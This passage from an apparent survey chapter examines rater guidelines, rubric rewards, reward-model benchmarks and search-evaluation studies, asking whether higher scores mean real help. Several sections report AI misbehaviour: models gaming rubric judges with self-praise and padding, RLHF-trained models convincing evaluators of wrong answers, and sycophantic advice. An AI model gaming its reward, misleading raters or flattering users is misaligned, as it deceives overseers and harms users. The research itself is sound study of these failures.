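A wide range of predicted scores also doesn't show whether raters fall into two groups with firm preferences or would answer differently tomorrow. If their preferences are firm, it might help to ask users what they want or to adapt to them individually. If their answers would change, there is no stable preference to adapt to. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating a small subset of comparisons in each dataset, which would help distinguish the two cases with modest extra labeling. They leave open whether filtering or reweighting labels on that basis would produce a better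 reward model.

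## How rating instructions define quality

Raters also disagree when they have no instructions, because "helpful" can mean correct, quick to read or suited to a beginner, and each rater has to pick a meaning. A rating guideline sets the meaning in advance with rules that a stranger can apply in a few minutes. Anything the rules leave out won't affect the ratings, however much users care about it.

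### Google's two scales

Google's manual for its raters is the best-documented guideline in search. The current edition, *General Guidelines* (2025), is 182 pages long. Outside companies employ about 16,000 people to apply it, according to *Explaining Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (Rijo, 2026). Raters must set aside their own opinions and judge on behalf of people who live in the task's region and speak its language.

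The Needs Met scale measures how well a result serves the person who typed the query:

| Grade | When a result earns it |
|---|---|
| Fully Meets | The user clearly wants one specific result, and this is it |
| Highly Meets | Very helpful for any reasonable reading of the query |
| Moderately Meets | Helpful for any reasonable reading |
| Slightly Meets | Less helpful for a reasonable reading, or helpful for an unlikely one |
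| Fails to Meet | Useless to nearly everyone, for example because it is off-topic |

Raters therefore have to work out what the user meant before they grade anything. They research the query and sort its possible meanings by how many people are likely to mean each one. For "apple", the computer company is the dominant meaning and the fruit is a common one. For "hot dog", an obscure film from 1984 is an unlikely meaning, so a good page about it gets only Slightly Meets, and there is "no chance" that the user meant an overheated pet. Raters also assume that people want current information, so a search for "iphone" meant the first model in 2007 and the iPhone 13 in 2022.

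Google decides by policy how raters should interpret some ambiguous searches. Someone who searches for "breast" could want health information or pornography. Raters must treat the health meaning as dominant, even if many users want pornography. There are good reasons for this rule, but it means that a high score doesn't always show that most users got what they were looking for.

The worked examples are just as specific. A page that correctly reveals which county Monmouth, Illinois, is in, but only through passing remarks about a local college, gets Slightly Meets. A page that quotes an actor who thinks the film *Oppenheimer* lasts almost three hours gets Fails to Meet, because the quotation gives the user no confidence in the answer. Many people would find the second page mildly useful, and without the example some raters would probably have graded it that way.

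Raters score Page Quality without considering the query, on a scale from Lowest to Highest with half-steps in between. They first check whether the page has a harmful or deceptive purpose, or is untrustworthy or spammy, and if so rate it Lowest. Otherwise they judge how well the page achieves its purpose, and consider the effort, originality and skill behind the main content, its accuracy, and the reputation of the site and the author. Standards are higher for topics that could seriously affect someone's health, money or safety.

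Since only one of the scales depends on the query, the two grades can conflict. An excellent page about pianos still gets Fails to Meet if the user asked how many octaves a guitar has. A page that is on topic but untrustworthy can't get Highly Meets, and a scam or a page of gibberish gets Fails to Meet. Google makes an exception when the user clearly asks for a particular website, which then gets Fully Meets regardless of its quality.

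Google also tells raters who are undecided between two Page Quality grades to choose the lower one, and those undecided between three to choose the middle one. These rules make grades more consistent but add no information about the page.

Other rules keep certain faults out of the ratings. Raters see interactive results, such as calculators, as screenshots, so they must assume that these work. They also mustn't mark down a weather or share price box for being out of date, because hours or days may pass before they see it. Both rules are sensible, but a broken calculator can get full marks, so Google has to find such faults in some other way. For Page Quality, at least, raters who believe a page is good or bad for a reason the manual doesn't cover can grade it accordingly and explain why in a comment.

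### What Google uses the ratings for

Most of this work is for comparing versions of the search engine. Google's *An overview of our rater guidelines for Search* explains that in a "side-by-side" test, a rater sees one set of results from the current version and another from a version with a proposed improvement. Rijo reports that Google ran 124,942 of these tests in 2023, along with 16,871 experiments on live traffic.

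Google also combines the ratings into a measure called information satisfaction, which runs from 0 to 100. Pandu Nayak, then its vice president of search, estimated in federal court testimony in 2023 that losing Wikipedia entirely would lower the score by roughly half a point. A very large loss on some queries can therefore change the average only slightly.

Google told site owners in its *search quality rater guidelines update* (2023) that the ratings "don't directly influence ranking". In the manual, it also tells raters that no single rating can move a page up or down, but adds that ratings help improve search engines by providing examples of helpful and unhelpful results. Rijo writes that court records show Google's systems learning from some of the data. So Google uses the ratings for some training as well as testing.

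Language model developers depend on their raters more directly than search companies do, because preference labels shape the model itself. A flawed search guideline may lead Google to launch the wrong change, but engineers can still notice the problem in a live experiment, whereas flawed labelling instructions affect the model before any user sees an answer.

### Three kinds of instructions for judging chatbots

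The 2025 edition of Google's manual added examples for AI Overviews, the language model summaries in Google's search results, according to Search Engine Land's *Google updates search quality raters guidelines adding AI Overview examples*. The first published instructions for training chatbots were much looser.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic mostly let crowdworkers use their own intuitions about what "helpful" meant. They hoped a large, varied dataset would be worth as much as a smaller one with more intensive checks. They collected comparisons for harmlessness separately, so raters seldom had to weigh helpfulness against harmlessness. The two conflicted mainly when Anthropic trained a single model on both kinds of data.

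OpenAI asked its InstructGPT raters to judge whether outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless, but it changed the order of priority between training and evaluation. When raters labelled training data, they put helpfulness to the user first. In the final evaluations, they put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because OpenAI said these were what it really cared about. It explained that prioritizing them during training would have required difficult decisions about when a model should refuse, which it left for later work.

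The instructions for the final evaluations also allowed raters to prefer a much more helpful answer that was only slightly less truthful or harmless, unless the task was in a high-stakes area such as medical or legal advice. For borderline cases, raters were to ask themselves which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant who was trying to help them. The exception for high-stakes areas resembles Google's stricter standards for pages about health and money.

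OpenAI reported that InstructGPT usually followed instructions even when the result could cause harm. When a prompt asked for maximally biased text, InstructGPT produced more toxic output than GPT-3 models of the same size. This looks more like a consequence of the rating instructions, which put the user's request first, than of careless labelling.

A third approach is to publish a full description of how the model should behave. OpenAI released its Model Spec in May 2024 and said it intended researchers and data labellers to use it as a guideline when creating RLHF data. The Spec ranks instructions by who gave them, so a developer's instruction usually outranks a user's, and sets limits that neither can override. It also includes example conversations with better and worse answers, much like the examples in Google's manual.

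To see how much the choice of instructions matters, suppose someone asks: "How many cups of valerian tea will cure my insomnia?" Answer A recommends two cups an hour before bed and promises that the insomnia will be gone within two weeks. Answer B explains that research hasn't shown valerian to cure insomnia, mentions that people who try it often have a cup before bed, and suggests seeing a doctor if the problem continues. This is how raters would probably choose:

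| Instructions | Likely choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's comparisons, 2022 | Split | Some raters like the direct answer, others notice the false promise |
| InstructGPT, training data | A, or split | A does what the user asked, and truthfulness comes second |
| InstructGPT, final evaluation | B | Truthfulness comes first, and the question is medical |
| Model Spec | B | The model should be honest and correct a false assumption |

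The second row is the most debatable. A rater could reasonably object that a false answer isn't helpful at all, in which case B wins under every set of instructions. Putting helpfulness above truthfulness changes the result only if raters treat the two as separate or don't know that the promise is false. Two careful raters following the Model Spec might also disagree about whether B should mention the doctor, because the Spec discourages unnecessary warnings.

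### Agreement on the wrong thing

Detailed rules can greatly increase agreement between raters. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues tested this in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2022), where three groups of 20 people labelled the same 200 social media posts as hateful or not. The group that followed their own views reached a kappa of 0.20, while the group with detailed guidelines reached 0.78. A short definition alone did not help, as the group that received one reached only 0.15.

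The experiment was about hate speech, and helpfulness may be harder to write rules for. The experiment also can't show that the group with detailed guidelines was more correct. Röttger and colleagues argue that detailed rules suit a dataset that should apply one agreed standard, while open instructions suit one that should record what different people believe.

Raters can agree more and still produce worse labels. Suppose three raters use their own judgement, and each picks the better answer 75% of the time. If their errors are independent, any two of them agree on 62.5% of pairs, and the majority of the three is right 84% of the time. Now suppose they all follow a simple rule, such as "choose the answer that cites more sources", which picks the better answer 80% of the time. Each rater is more accurate than before, and all three agree on every pair, but the majority is right only 80% of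 the time because they all make the same mistakes.

A developer who looked only at agreement would choose the rule. They would need a separate measure of which answers were better to see that the labels had got worse, and such a measure is hard to get for open-ended questions.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the evidence for tighter procedures. It gathered 40 million preference pairs, one of the largest open preference datasets, and trained reward models on 26 million of them. Human raters followed a strict protocol for a smaller set of pairs. Each pair came with its own short guideline and notes on the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, and what a user would want from a good answer. A language model drafted these notes, and raters checked and edited them for the human-labelled pairs.

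The protocol also required raters to check factual claims with a search engine and to have a language model run any code. They could ask other language models for help, but couldn't leave the decision to them. The human labels were then used both to find the reward model's weak points and as examples for the language models that labelled most of the data.

Liu and colleagues ran experiments with parts of their method removed and report that the results confirm the importance of the human labels and the protocol. One of their models with 8 billion parameters averaged 79.3% across seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8% for the best earlier open model in their comparison, which had 70 billion. The protocol can't explain all of the improvement, because the amount of data and newer starting models also contributed.

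The gains were also uneven. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 75.1% on a benchmark that tests for correct answers, 10.7 points more than the older model. It scored 70.6% on a benchmark of real human preferences, 6.4 points more. We would expect this if the protocol mainly helped raters with things they could look up or run. But preferences are noisier than facts, which limits how high any model can score on the second benchmark, so the smaller gain might have appeared under any protocol.

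Judging instructions by benchmark scores is also a problem when a company defines quality differently from the benchmark's creators, because its reward model can lose points for correctly following the company's guideline. Gehrmann points out that a reward model has to reflect the policies of the organisation that builds it, such as which requests to refuse. He concludes that such models aren't really comparable, and questions how useful a general benchmark for them is.

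Liu and colleagues also chose comparisons over absolute scores, although they note that absolute scoring has worked better elsewhere. They thought it impractical to hold both people and language models to one shared standard. Google does try to hold its human raters to a shared standard, which takes many pages of examples.

Even a long specification leaves room for disagreement. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) had three leading language models judge whether answers complied with OpenAI's Model Spec. Their agreement, a kappa of about 0.42, is usually considered moderate. The scenarios were chosen to put two values in conflict, so agreement on everyday requests is probably higher. A review of the disputed cases found that the judges often interpreted the same passage differently.

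### Turning the guideline into the reward

With a rubric reward, the score comes directly from the criteria, so developers no longer need a rater to read the guideline and turn it into a preference. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a widely cited version of the method and tests it on medical and scientific questions.

They first had a language model write between 7 and 20 criteria for each question, usually with a good reference answer to work from. Each criterion belonged to one of four categories, which determined its weight: essential (1.0), important (0.7), optional (0.3) or pitfall (0.9). A pitfall is a common mistake, and an answer meets the criterion by avoiding it. A second language model then checked the answer against each criterion. The reward is the weight of the criteria it met, divided by the total weight:

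reward = sum of (weight × 1 if met, 0 if not) / sum of weights

A short invented rubric for the valerian question could look like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains that research hasn't shown a cure | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Advises seeing a doctor if the problem continues | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Mentions a usual amount | 0.3 | Yes | Yes |
| Avoids promising a result | 0.9 | No | Yes |

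Answer A gets 0.3/2.9, or 0.10, and answer B gets 1.0. During training, the policy generates a group of answers to the same question. Those that score above the group's average become more likely, and the others become less likely.

Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single overall score from 1 to 10. This usually worked better than adding up fixed weights, perhaps because a judge can consider how well an answer meets a criterion. But it makes the score harder to explain, and explainable scores are part of the reason for using a rubric.

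Training a model with 7 billion parameters on rubric rewards led to relative improvements of up to 31% on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The comparison was with a model whose judge had given overall scores without a rubric. HealthBench isn't a fully independent test of the method, because the training closely resembled it. HealthBench also uses a language model to score answers against a list of criteria, in this case written by physicians. The gain was much smaller on GPQA-Diamond, which has an answer key, but this doesn't show that the method failed, because a new reward can't easily teach a small model more science.

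Rubric scores are easier to interpret than a reward model's scores, because a developer can look up which criteria an answer missed if it scored 0.66. If a criterion is wrong, the developer can change it without collecting thousands of new labels.

### Meeting the criteria without a better answer

An answer C that repeats everything in answer B and adds 600 words of padding would also get 1.0, because none of the four criteria covers length. If the judge tends to be lenient with long answers, padded answers like C will score higher than answers like B on harder questions, where the shorter answer misses a criterion and the padded one appears to cover it. Training then makes padding more common.

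Researchers saw similar problems before anybody used rubrics. Gehrmann recounts how developers trained translation and summarisation systems on metrics that counted words shared with a reference text. The systems learned to produce matching words in text that didn't read fluently. Developers responded by mixing in ordinary training or adding more hand-written rewards. The problem became much smaller once they had metrics that compared meaning.

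In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (2025), Huang, Zhuang and colleagues trained a language model on more than 10,000 rubrics. Early in training, the model began to score higher by opening with compliments to the user and praising its own answer, though neither made the answers better. The team studied the answers with unusually high rewards, wrote a separate rubric describing these tricks, and used it in later training to penalise them. This worked for the tricks they had found, but someone has to notice a new trick before a rubric can be written to penalise it.

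*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei and colleagues, 2025) tries to make this a routine part of training. At intervals, a language model compares answers from the current policy with answers from an earlier or reference version and turns the differences into new criteria. The researchers report improvements of up to 8% over training with fixed rubrics. But if the language model that writes the criteria favors the same flaws in answers as the judge, it won't add a criterion against them.

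Human preferences can provide an outside check on rubrics. Lv and colleagues had 16 raters compare long research reports, and in 2026 used the comparisons to train a model that writes a rubric for each question. A useful rubric should favour the reports that people preferred. This method again depends on raters who may disagree, but it requires the criteria to match something other than another language model's opinion.

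Google faces a related problem because site owners can also read its criteria. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Updates Helpful Content Page With Main Content & EOT/SA* describes how Google now tells them which qualities its raters look for, such as effort and originality. A site owner who fakes the signs of effort may fool a rater, but that one rating won't raise the page's position, whereas a policy that fools its judge gets a higher reward for that answer.

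Adding criteria can also cause new problems. For the general chat training of its Kimi K2 model in 2025, Moonshot included rules against opening with praise and against explaining why an answer was good. The company acknowledged in its technical report that rules discouraging a model from commenting on its own answer can also discourage honest caveats. The model is then likely to sound confident even when a question is ambiguous or a matter of opinion.

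## Whether a higher score means more help for the user

An answer can meet every criterion in a rubric and still leave the user no better off. To find out how often this happens, researchers must compare scores with something outside the scoring system. They can test whether a better score leads to a better system, for example whether the more accurate of two reward models trains the better policy. They can also test whether people achieve more with the system they prefer. If people often prefer answers that don't help them, even a reward model that predicts their preferences perfectly will train a policy to give such answers.

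For decades, search researchers also seldom checked whether a higher score meant more help for the user. Sanderson, Paramita and colleagues (2010), in *Do User Preferences and Evaluation Measures Line Up?*, find this surprising, since test collections are meant to stand in for users. The first tests with real searchers, around 2000, had discouraging results.

### Better rankings, similar results for searchers

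In *Do Batch and User Evaluations Give the Same Results?*, Hersh, Turpin and colleagues (2000) first looked for the largest improvement they could get on a test collection. They built the collection from 14 older TREC topics and four years of *Financial Times* articles, then tried different formulas for weighting query words. The best was a version of Okapi, the family of formulas that includes BM25. Its average precision, which rises when relevant documents rank earlier, was 81% higher than an older formula's.

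Twelve librarians and twelve graduate students then searched on six new topics, three with each formula, through identical interfaces. They had 20 minutes per topic. One task was to find as many countries as possible that import Cuban sugar and save a document for each. Their score was the share of all known answers that their saved documents covered.

Searchers covered 39% of the answers with Okapi and 33% with the older formula. This 18% relative improvement wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.226), and all of it came from the Cuban sugar topic.

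The team checked whether Okapi had lost its advantage on the new topics. It still scored 17.6% higher than the old formula on average, down from 81%. But the topics where its score improved most weren't the ones where people did better. For a topic about declining birth rates, the score more than quadrupled and the searchers did no better. On two other topics, Okapi scored lower than the old formula, and the searchers did equally well with both.

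Hersh and colleagues concluded that the two kinds of evaluation give different results. Their averages are weaker evidence for this than they may seem, because the searchers' 18.2% gain was almost the same as the 17.6% gain on the test collection. With only six topics, the experiment couldn't distinguish a real gain of that size from luck. The mismatch between topics is better evidence. The team called for experiments with more queries and more varied tasks.

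In *Why Batch and User Evaluations Do Not Give the Same Results* (2001), Turpin and Hersh looked for an explanation. *The Good and the Bad System* (Al-Maskari, Sanderson and colleagues, 2008) reports that 24 people in their study answered six factual questions using one of two systems, whose average precision was 0.27 and 0.35. People with the better system didn't give significantly more correct answers. According to *User Adaptation* (Smith and Kantor, 2008), people with the weaker system made up for it by entering three times as many queries. On a second task, which resembled the search for sugar importers, the difference in queries wasn't significant, so extra queries may not fully explain the results.

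Smith and Kantor tested the explanation by deliberately giving people worse Google results. They asked 36 people to find good sources of information on 12 topics and told them they were using Google. During the middle four topics, a third of the participants saw lists that started at Google's 300th result. Another third usually saw equally poor lists but occasionally a better one. One of the researchers later judged the sources without knowing which version had produced them.

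People with the poor lists found as many good sources as everyone else. Sanderson and colleagues report that these participants entered more queries, which seems to have made up for the bad results. The group that always saw poor lists didn't take significantly longer. However, the participants had no time limit, and a $40 prize for the best searcher gave them a reason to keep trying. Someone looking up a bus timetable, with no prize to win, might give up.

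The same thing could hide a decline in the quality of a chatbot's answers. A user who gets a poor answer can rephrase the question or add the detail that the model missed. If developers count only the tasks that users finish, a worse model could look as good as a better one.

### When a better ranking does help

Al-Maskari and colleagues thought the earlier experiments had used too few topics, so they used 56 from TREC. They recruited 61 students but left five out of the analysis because of problems with how they completed the task. For each topic, they used the highest- and lowest-scoring of three search engines. Each student searched for eight topics, four with the higher-scoring engine and four with the lower-scoring one, and had seven minutes per topic to save as many relevant documents as possible.

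Average precision was 0.20 for the better engines and 0.05 for the worse ones. With the better engines, students typically saved 3.4 relevant documents instead of 2.2, and entered 3.3 queries instead of 4.1.

The advantage depended on how far apart the two engines' scores were. Al-Maskari and colleagues divided the topics into four groups of 14 by the difference in score. In the group with the smallest difference, 0.03 against 0.02, students didn't save significantly more relevant documents with the better engine. When the team regrouped the topics by relative difference, the advantage disappeared in the lowest group, where the better engine scored about 30% higher. Turpin and Hersh's two systems also differed by 30%, so this study would lead us to expect their result. But with only 14 topics in a group, a small real benefit could easily fail to reach significance.

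The experiment also favoured a positive result in two ways. The team chose the best and worst engine separately for each topic, which creates larger differences than a user would normally see when switching between two real products. They also measured success by how well users found documents that TREC's raters had marked relevant, which isn't quite the same as whether users completed a task of their own.

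The students' opinions were a less reliable guide to which engine was better than their results were. In the group with the largest difference in scores, students saved 5.0 relevant documents with the better engine and 3.2 with the worse one. Their satisfaction, on a four-point scale, was 2.35 and 2.21, which was not a significant difference. In an earlier experiment by Hersh and colleagues, people who found a search easy or felt confident that they had found everything tended to do better, but satisfaction with the results did not predict success.

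### What people choose when they see both lists

Sanderson and colleagues instead asked people which of two lists of ten search results they preferred. Participants saw the lists side by side, along with the query and a description of what the searcher wanted. They could also answer that the two were equally good or that neither was relevant. The lists came from 19 real entries to a TREC evaluation, and the team chose pairs of similar quality.

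They recruited 342 people through Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. One in five comparisons was a trap, with results for an unrelated topic on one side. The team rejected the 46 people who chose the unrelated results, which left 296. The whole study, including pilots, cost just under $60.

They then checked whether the majority preferred the list with the higher nDCG:

| Pairs of lists | Majority preferred the higher score | No preference | Majority preferred the lower score |
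|---|---|---|---|
| All 247 pairs | 65% | 9% | 27% |
| One list had no relevant results (122 pairs) | 72% | 8% | 20% |
| Both lists had relevant results (125 pairs) | 58% | 9% | 34% |

People usually preferred the list with the higher nDCG, but they preferred the lower-scoring list in about a quarter of the pairs. Much of the agreement came from easy cases in which one list had nothing relevant. When both lists had relevant results, simply counting those results was nearly useless for predicting preference, with 49% of majorities agreeing with the count and 42% disagreeing. Sirotkin (2011), in *Predicting User Preferences*, found that taking more results into account can also make a measure worse at predicting what people prefer, so evaluators can't assume that more judgements will help.

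The participants' comments explain some of the disagreements. Many wanted a particular website, such as ESPN's home page or a Wikipedia article. Others mentioned advertisements, dead links or repeated entries. A relevance judgement covers one document at a time, so it can't record that the same page appears three times in a list.

These results are compatible with the earlier ones. People who see two lists side by side can notice a small difference and choose accordingly, without using either list. If they have only the weaker list, they may never notice what is missing, or may find it with another query. Sanderson and colleagues warn that a preference for one list does not show whether people will be more satisfied or complete their tasks more effectively, and they leave that question to future research.

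Preference labels for language models also come from side-by-side comparisons, usually by raters who don't act on either answer. These comparisons are sensitive to small differences, which is useful for training, but the search experiments give little reason to assume that those differences matter when someone uses the answer.

### Does a more accurate reward model train a better policy?

Benchmarks such as RewardBench serve as test collections for reward models. They contain prompts with a better and a worse answer, and a reward model's accuracy is the share of pairs in which it scores the better answer higher. Measuring accuracy takes minutes, whereas training a policy with each candidate reward model is expensive. But the benchmark is only useful if a more accurate reward model also trains a better policy.

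An early test found a loose connection. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models from the same small Llama model, with varying shares of the training labels reversed. Each of the ten was used in turn as the "true" measure of quality, with the others as imperfect proxies for it. This produced many pairs of proxy and true measure without any human judgements.

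For each pair they calculated

share of improvement kept = (S_proxy − S_start) / (S_true − S_start)

where S is the average score that the "true" reward model gives to a policy's answers. S_start is for the untrained policy, S_true for a policy trained on the true reward and S_proxy for one trained on the proxy. If the three scores are 1.0, 3.0 and 2.2, training on the proxy has kept 1.2 of a possible 2.0 points, or 60%.

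The team used each reward model for best-of-n sampling and for PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the reinforcement learning algorithm OpenAI used for InstructGPT. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes several answers and the reward model picks one, so the policy doesn't change. The rank correlation between accuracy and the outcome was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. Reward models with similar accuracy produced policies of quite different quality.

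Accuracy also did not reliably identify the reward model that produced the best policy. The researchers took the most accurate reward model, found its policy's rank among all the policies, and averaged one divided by that rank. This average would be 1 if the policy always came first and 0.5 if it always came second. It was 0.63 for best-of-n and 0.52 for PPO.

Testing a reward model on the right subject didn't always help either. With best-of-n, accuracy on mathematics was the best predictor of results in mathematics, but with PPO the correlation between the two was only 0.15. For general chat, accuracy on safety questions predicted the outcome of PPO better than accuracy on chat did. Wen and colleagues suggest that different kinds of prompts affect one another during training. They did make the benchmark a better predictor by extending it to several answers per prompt.

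This setup omits some causes of failure in real reward models. Randomly reversed labels create errors with no consistent direction, whereas human raters may share a preference for confident or well-formatted answers. The team also set the KL penalty to zero, so nothing kept the policy close to its starting point.

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), Frick, Li and colleagues introduced a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations. They calculated 12 metrics in 12 domains for each reward model, using both human preferences and questions with checkable answers. As the final test, they trained copies of a small Llama model with different reward models and put them on a public website, where visitors compared anonymous answers and voted. This let them see which metrics could predict the votes without the work of training and testing a model.

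Accuracy on human preference pairs was among the best predictors. The study also found that a reward model's results in its weaker domains could be more informative than its average, which makes sense if training exploits the areas where high reward is easiest to get. But the votes used as the final test were also preferences, so the study is good evidence that a reward model that predicts choices well can be used to train a policy that people choose. It leaves open whether those people were better off.

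RewardBench 2 (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is the successor to RewardBench. It uses new prompts written by people, and in most categories the reward model has to pick the one good answer out of four, so a random guess succeeds 25% of the time instead of 50%. Reward models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the original. Their RewardBench 2 scores correlated closely with how well they performed in best-of-n sampling.

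The relationship was weaker for reinforcement learning. A reward model with a very low score trained a poor policy, but above a certain level a higher score helped little. Reward models that started from a different base model than the policy tended to do worse in training than expected from their scores. A developer who downloads the top-ranked reward model could therefore end up with a worse policy than one who trains a lower-scoring reward model from the same base as the policy.

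Razin and colleagues offered a mathematical explanation for part of this in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025). Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but the speed of training also depends on how far apart they are. Suppose the policy writes answer A with probability p and otherwise writes B. As training shifts the policy towards A, the average reward rises at a rate of

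p(1 − p) × (r_A − r_B)

per unit of change in the log-odds of writing A. If p is 0.5 and A scores one point higher, the rate is 0.25. If A scores only 0.01 higher, the rate is 0.0025, a hundred times slower. Both reward models have the order right and get full marks for accuracy. Multiplying all the scores by 100 wouldn't solve the problem if the second model also has large gaps on other prompts, because those would grow as well.

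Razin and colleagues proved that a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy very slowly if it gives similar scores to the answers the policy is likely to write. A less accurate reward model that spreads those scores further apart can produce a better policy in the same time. This happened in their experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, although they too used another reward model as the true measure of quality.

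The best reward model for one policy may not be the best for another. A reward model that can separate excellent answers from terrible ones is of little use for training a policy that writes neither. Test collections have less of this problem because they are meant to compare finished systems, not to improve them. To judge how good a reward model is, researchers have to specify which policy it will train.

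### Plans that people liked and plans that worked

To find out whether preferred answers help, researchers have to watch people use them. Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) did this in *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* with step-by-step plans for solving mathematics and trivia questions. Four language models wrote two plans for each of 300 questions. The plans explained how to reach the answer but didn't reveal it.

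The 126 participants first saw both plans and chose the one they thought would help them solve the question more accurately or quickly. They then received one of the two at random, regardless of their choice, and followed it one step at a time. They had three minutes, with a calculator for mathematics and a Wikipedia search for trivia. The team collected 5,584 choices and 4,388 attempts to carry out a plan.

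A simple average of the results could mislead, since a strong participant may succeed with a bad plan. The researchers therefore used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates people's skill and the difficulty of the questions at the same time:

P(correct) = sigmoid(γ × (skill − difficulty))

Here γ is how sharply the question separates strong participants from weak ones. Each pair of question and plan counted as a separate test item, so a question could be easier with plan A than with plan B, in which case A was the more helpful plan. A similar formula covered the time people took.

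The team then checked how often various signals picked the more helpful plan of the two:

| Signal | Mathematics | Trivia |
|---|---|---|
| Plan that most users preferred | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| Plan that GPT-4o preferred as a judge | 58.7% | 56.3% |
| Plan that six reward models preferred | 51.3–60.0% | 50.7–53.3% |
| Plan that worked better for a GPT-4o agent | 57.3% | 62.7% |

Guessing would get 50%. With about 150 questions per subject, chance could easily move a result by eight points in either direction, so the users' choices can't be distinguished from guessing. The reward models had learned little about which plans work, but they were better at predicting which plan users would like, with 53 to 67% accuracy in mathematics and 60 to 66% in trivia.

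Part of the gap comes from noise in the helpfulness labels, because only about seven people on average carried out each plan. Suppose one plan leads to a correct answer 80% of the time and the other 65%. With seven attempts each, the better plan would score higher only about 73% of the time, counting half of the ties, so even a perfect judge would often appear to be wrong. The times that people took add some information, but not enough to make 100% a realistic target.

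Balepur and colleagues also ran a comparison that doesn't depend on these labels. Participants received a plan at random, so some got the one they had chosen and others the one they had rejected. With few exceptions, both groups were about equally accurate and fast. This also counts against the idea that people need different plans. If everyone knew what worked for them, those who got their choice should have done better.

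People generally did better with a plan than without one, and the more helpful plan in each pair led to clearly better results than the other, but participants couldn't tell in advance which one that would be. In one trivia question about the director Andrew Stanton, most people preferred a plan to look for his "biggest box office hit" over one that asked for his major films. Five of them typed in the phrase and ended up on the wrong film's page. Accuracy was 67% with the preferred plan and 100% with the other. In a basketball problem, most people chose the familiar method of adding up the whole season's points first. Only 30% of those who followed it got the answer right at the first attempt, while everyone who worked out the points per game succeeded.

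Users tended to prefer plans with fewer steps, and for trivia, shorter plans did help them more. But the reward models and GPT-4o, taken together, showed length bias on trivia, preferring plans with more steps. Both people and models also preferred trivia plans that repeated words from the question, though those plans weren't significantly more helpful.

Replacing preferences with a check for correctness wouldn't have solved the problem either, because a plan can be correct and still be hard to follow. The researchers looked at 100 failed attempts by users and by the GPT-4o agent, all with especially unhelpful plans, and found that most failures happened when the user or agent carried out a correct step badly.

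The evidence covers only one narrow kind of help. The mathematics and trivia questions had known answers, and participants had to choose between plans before trying either. Someone who has cooked from two recipes may judge them much better than these participants judged plans. Balepur and colleagues would like to see the experiment repeated in other areas. They don't suggest ignoring preferences, since an assistant that considered only results could become paternalistic, but they favour collecting more evidence of how well people do when they use the answers, at least for selected tasks. Their study cost about $4,000, which shows why developers usually just ask people what they like.

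### Wrong answers that convince people

When raters have to recognise a correct answer, their mistaken preferences affect training more directly. The policy can earn a higher reward by becoming more accurate or by making its mistakes harder to spot. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Jiaxin Wen et al., 2024) tests for the second effect.

In one study, people had three to ten minutes to judge whether a model's answers were correct. The tasks were programming problems and questions about long reading passages, all with known solutions. The researchers compared people's verdicts on the model's answers before and after RLHF.

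After training, the models convinced people more often but weren't better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted as correct rose by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and by 18 on the programming problems. Ordinary training made misleading answers more common because they scored well, even though the researchers hadn't asked the models to deceive anyone.

The time limit probably increased the effect, because people with an hour and a way to run the code would have caught more errors, though few paid raters have an hour per answer. The models were also small by today's standards. The experiment shows that the effect can occur in a standard setup, but its exact numbers shouldn't be applied to current products. A procedure like Liu and colleagues' protocol, which requires raters to look up facts and run code, directly addresses the problem of missed errors.

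### Flattering advice

Raters can't test advice about a quarrel by running it, as they can with code. The main worry with such advice is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when this makes its answer less accurate or works against the user's interest. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering, but that episode alone doesn't show how flattery affects people.

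In a 2026 paper in *Science*, Cheng and colleagues found that 11 language models approved of what users had done roughly 50% more often than human advisers did, including in cases that involved deception or other harm. They then ran three experiments with a total of 2,405 participants. Participants considered a conflict with someone else, in some cases a real one from their own lives, and were randomly assigned to receive either sycophantic or more critical responses.

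After a single exchange with a sycophantic model, people were more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to take responsibility or repair the conflict. Yet they rated the sycophantic responses as better, trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again. Because people were randomly assigned, the groups should otherwise have been similar, so the responses probably caused the differences.

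People's preferences among plans were almost unrelated to which plans worked, but here people preferred the responses with the worse effect. A reward model that learned these preferences accurately would push the policy toward those responses, and more labels from the same people wouldn't correct this. The labels would also leave out the other person in the quarrel, who never sees the response and may bear much of the harm.

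It is harder to establish whether the effect was bad for the users, because the experiments measured what people said they intended to do, not whether they later apologised or the relationship recovered. An apology might also be a mistake for someone who was in the right. Cheng and colleagues partly addressed this by using conflicts in which other people had largely agreed that the person asking was at fault. But for conflicts from participants' own lives, the researchers had only one side of the story, as a chatbot usually does.

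## Language models as raters

Human raters are slow and expensive as well as fallible. A typical TREC track takes six contractors two to four weeks, according to *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*, and somebody has to train and monitor them. An LLM judge, a language model prompted to grade or compare outputs in place of a human rater, can do similar work in minutes or hours. Language model developers have an even stronger reason to use one, because every round of training produces new answers that no person has seen.

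### How Bing chose its judge

The strongest industrial evidence for LLM judges comes from Microsoft's Bing search engine, which has used them alongside expert human raters for most of its offline measurements since late 2022. *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences* (Thomas, Spielman and colleagues, 2023) explains how Microsoft chose its judge.

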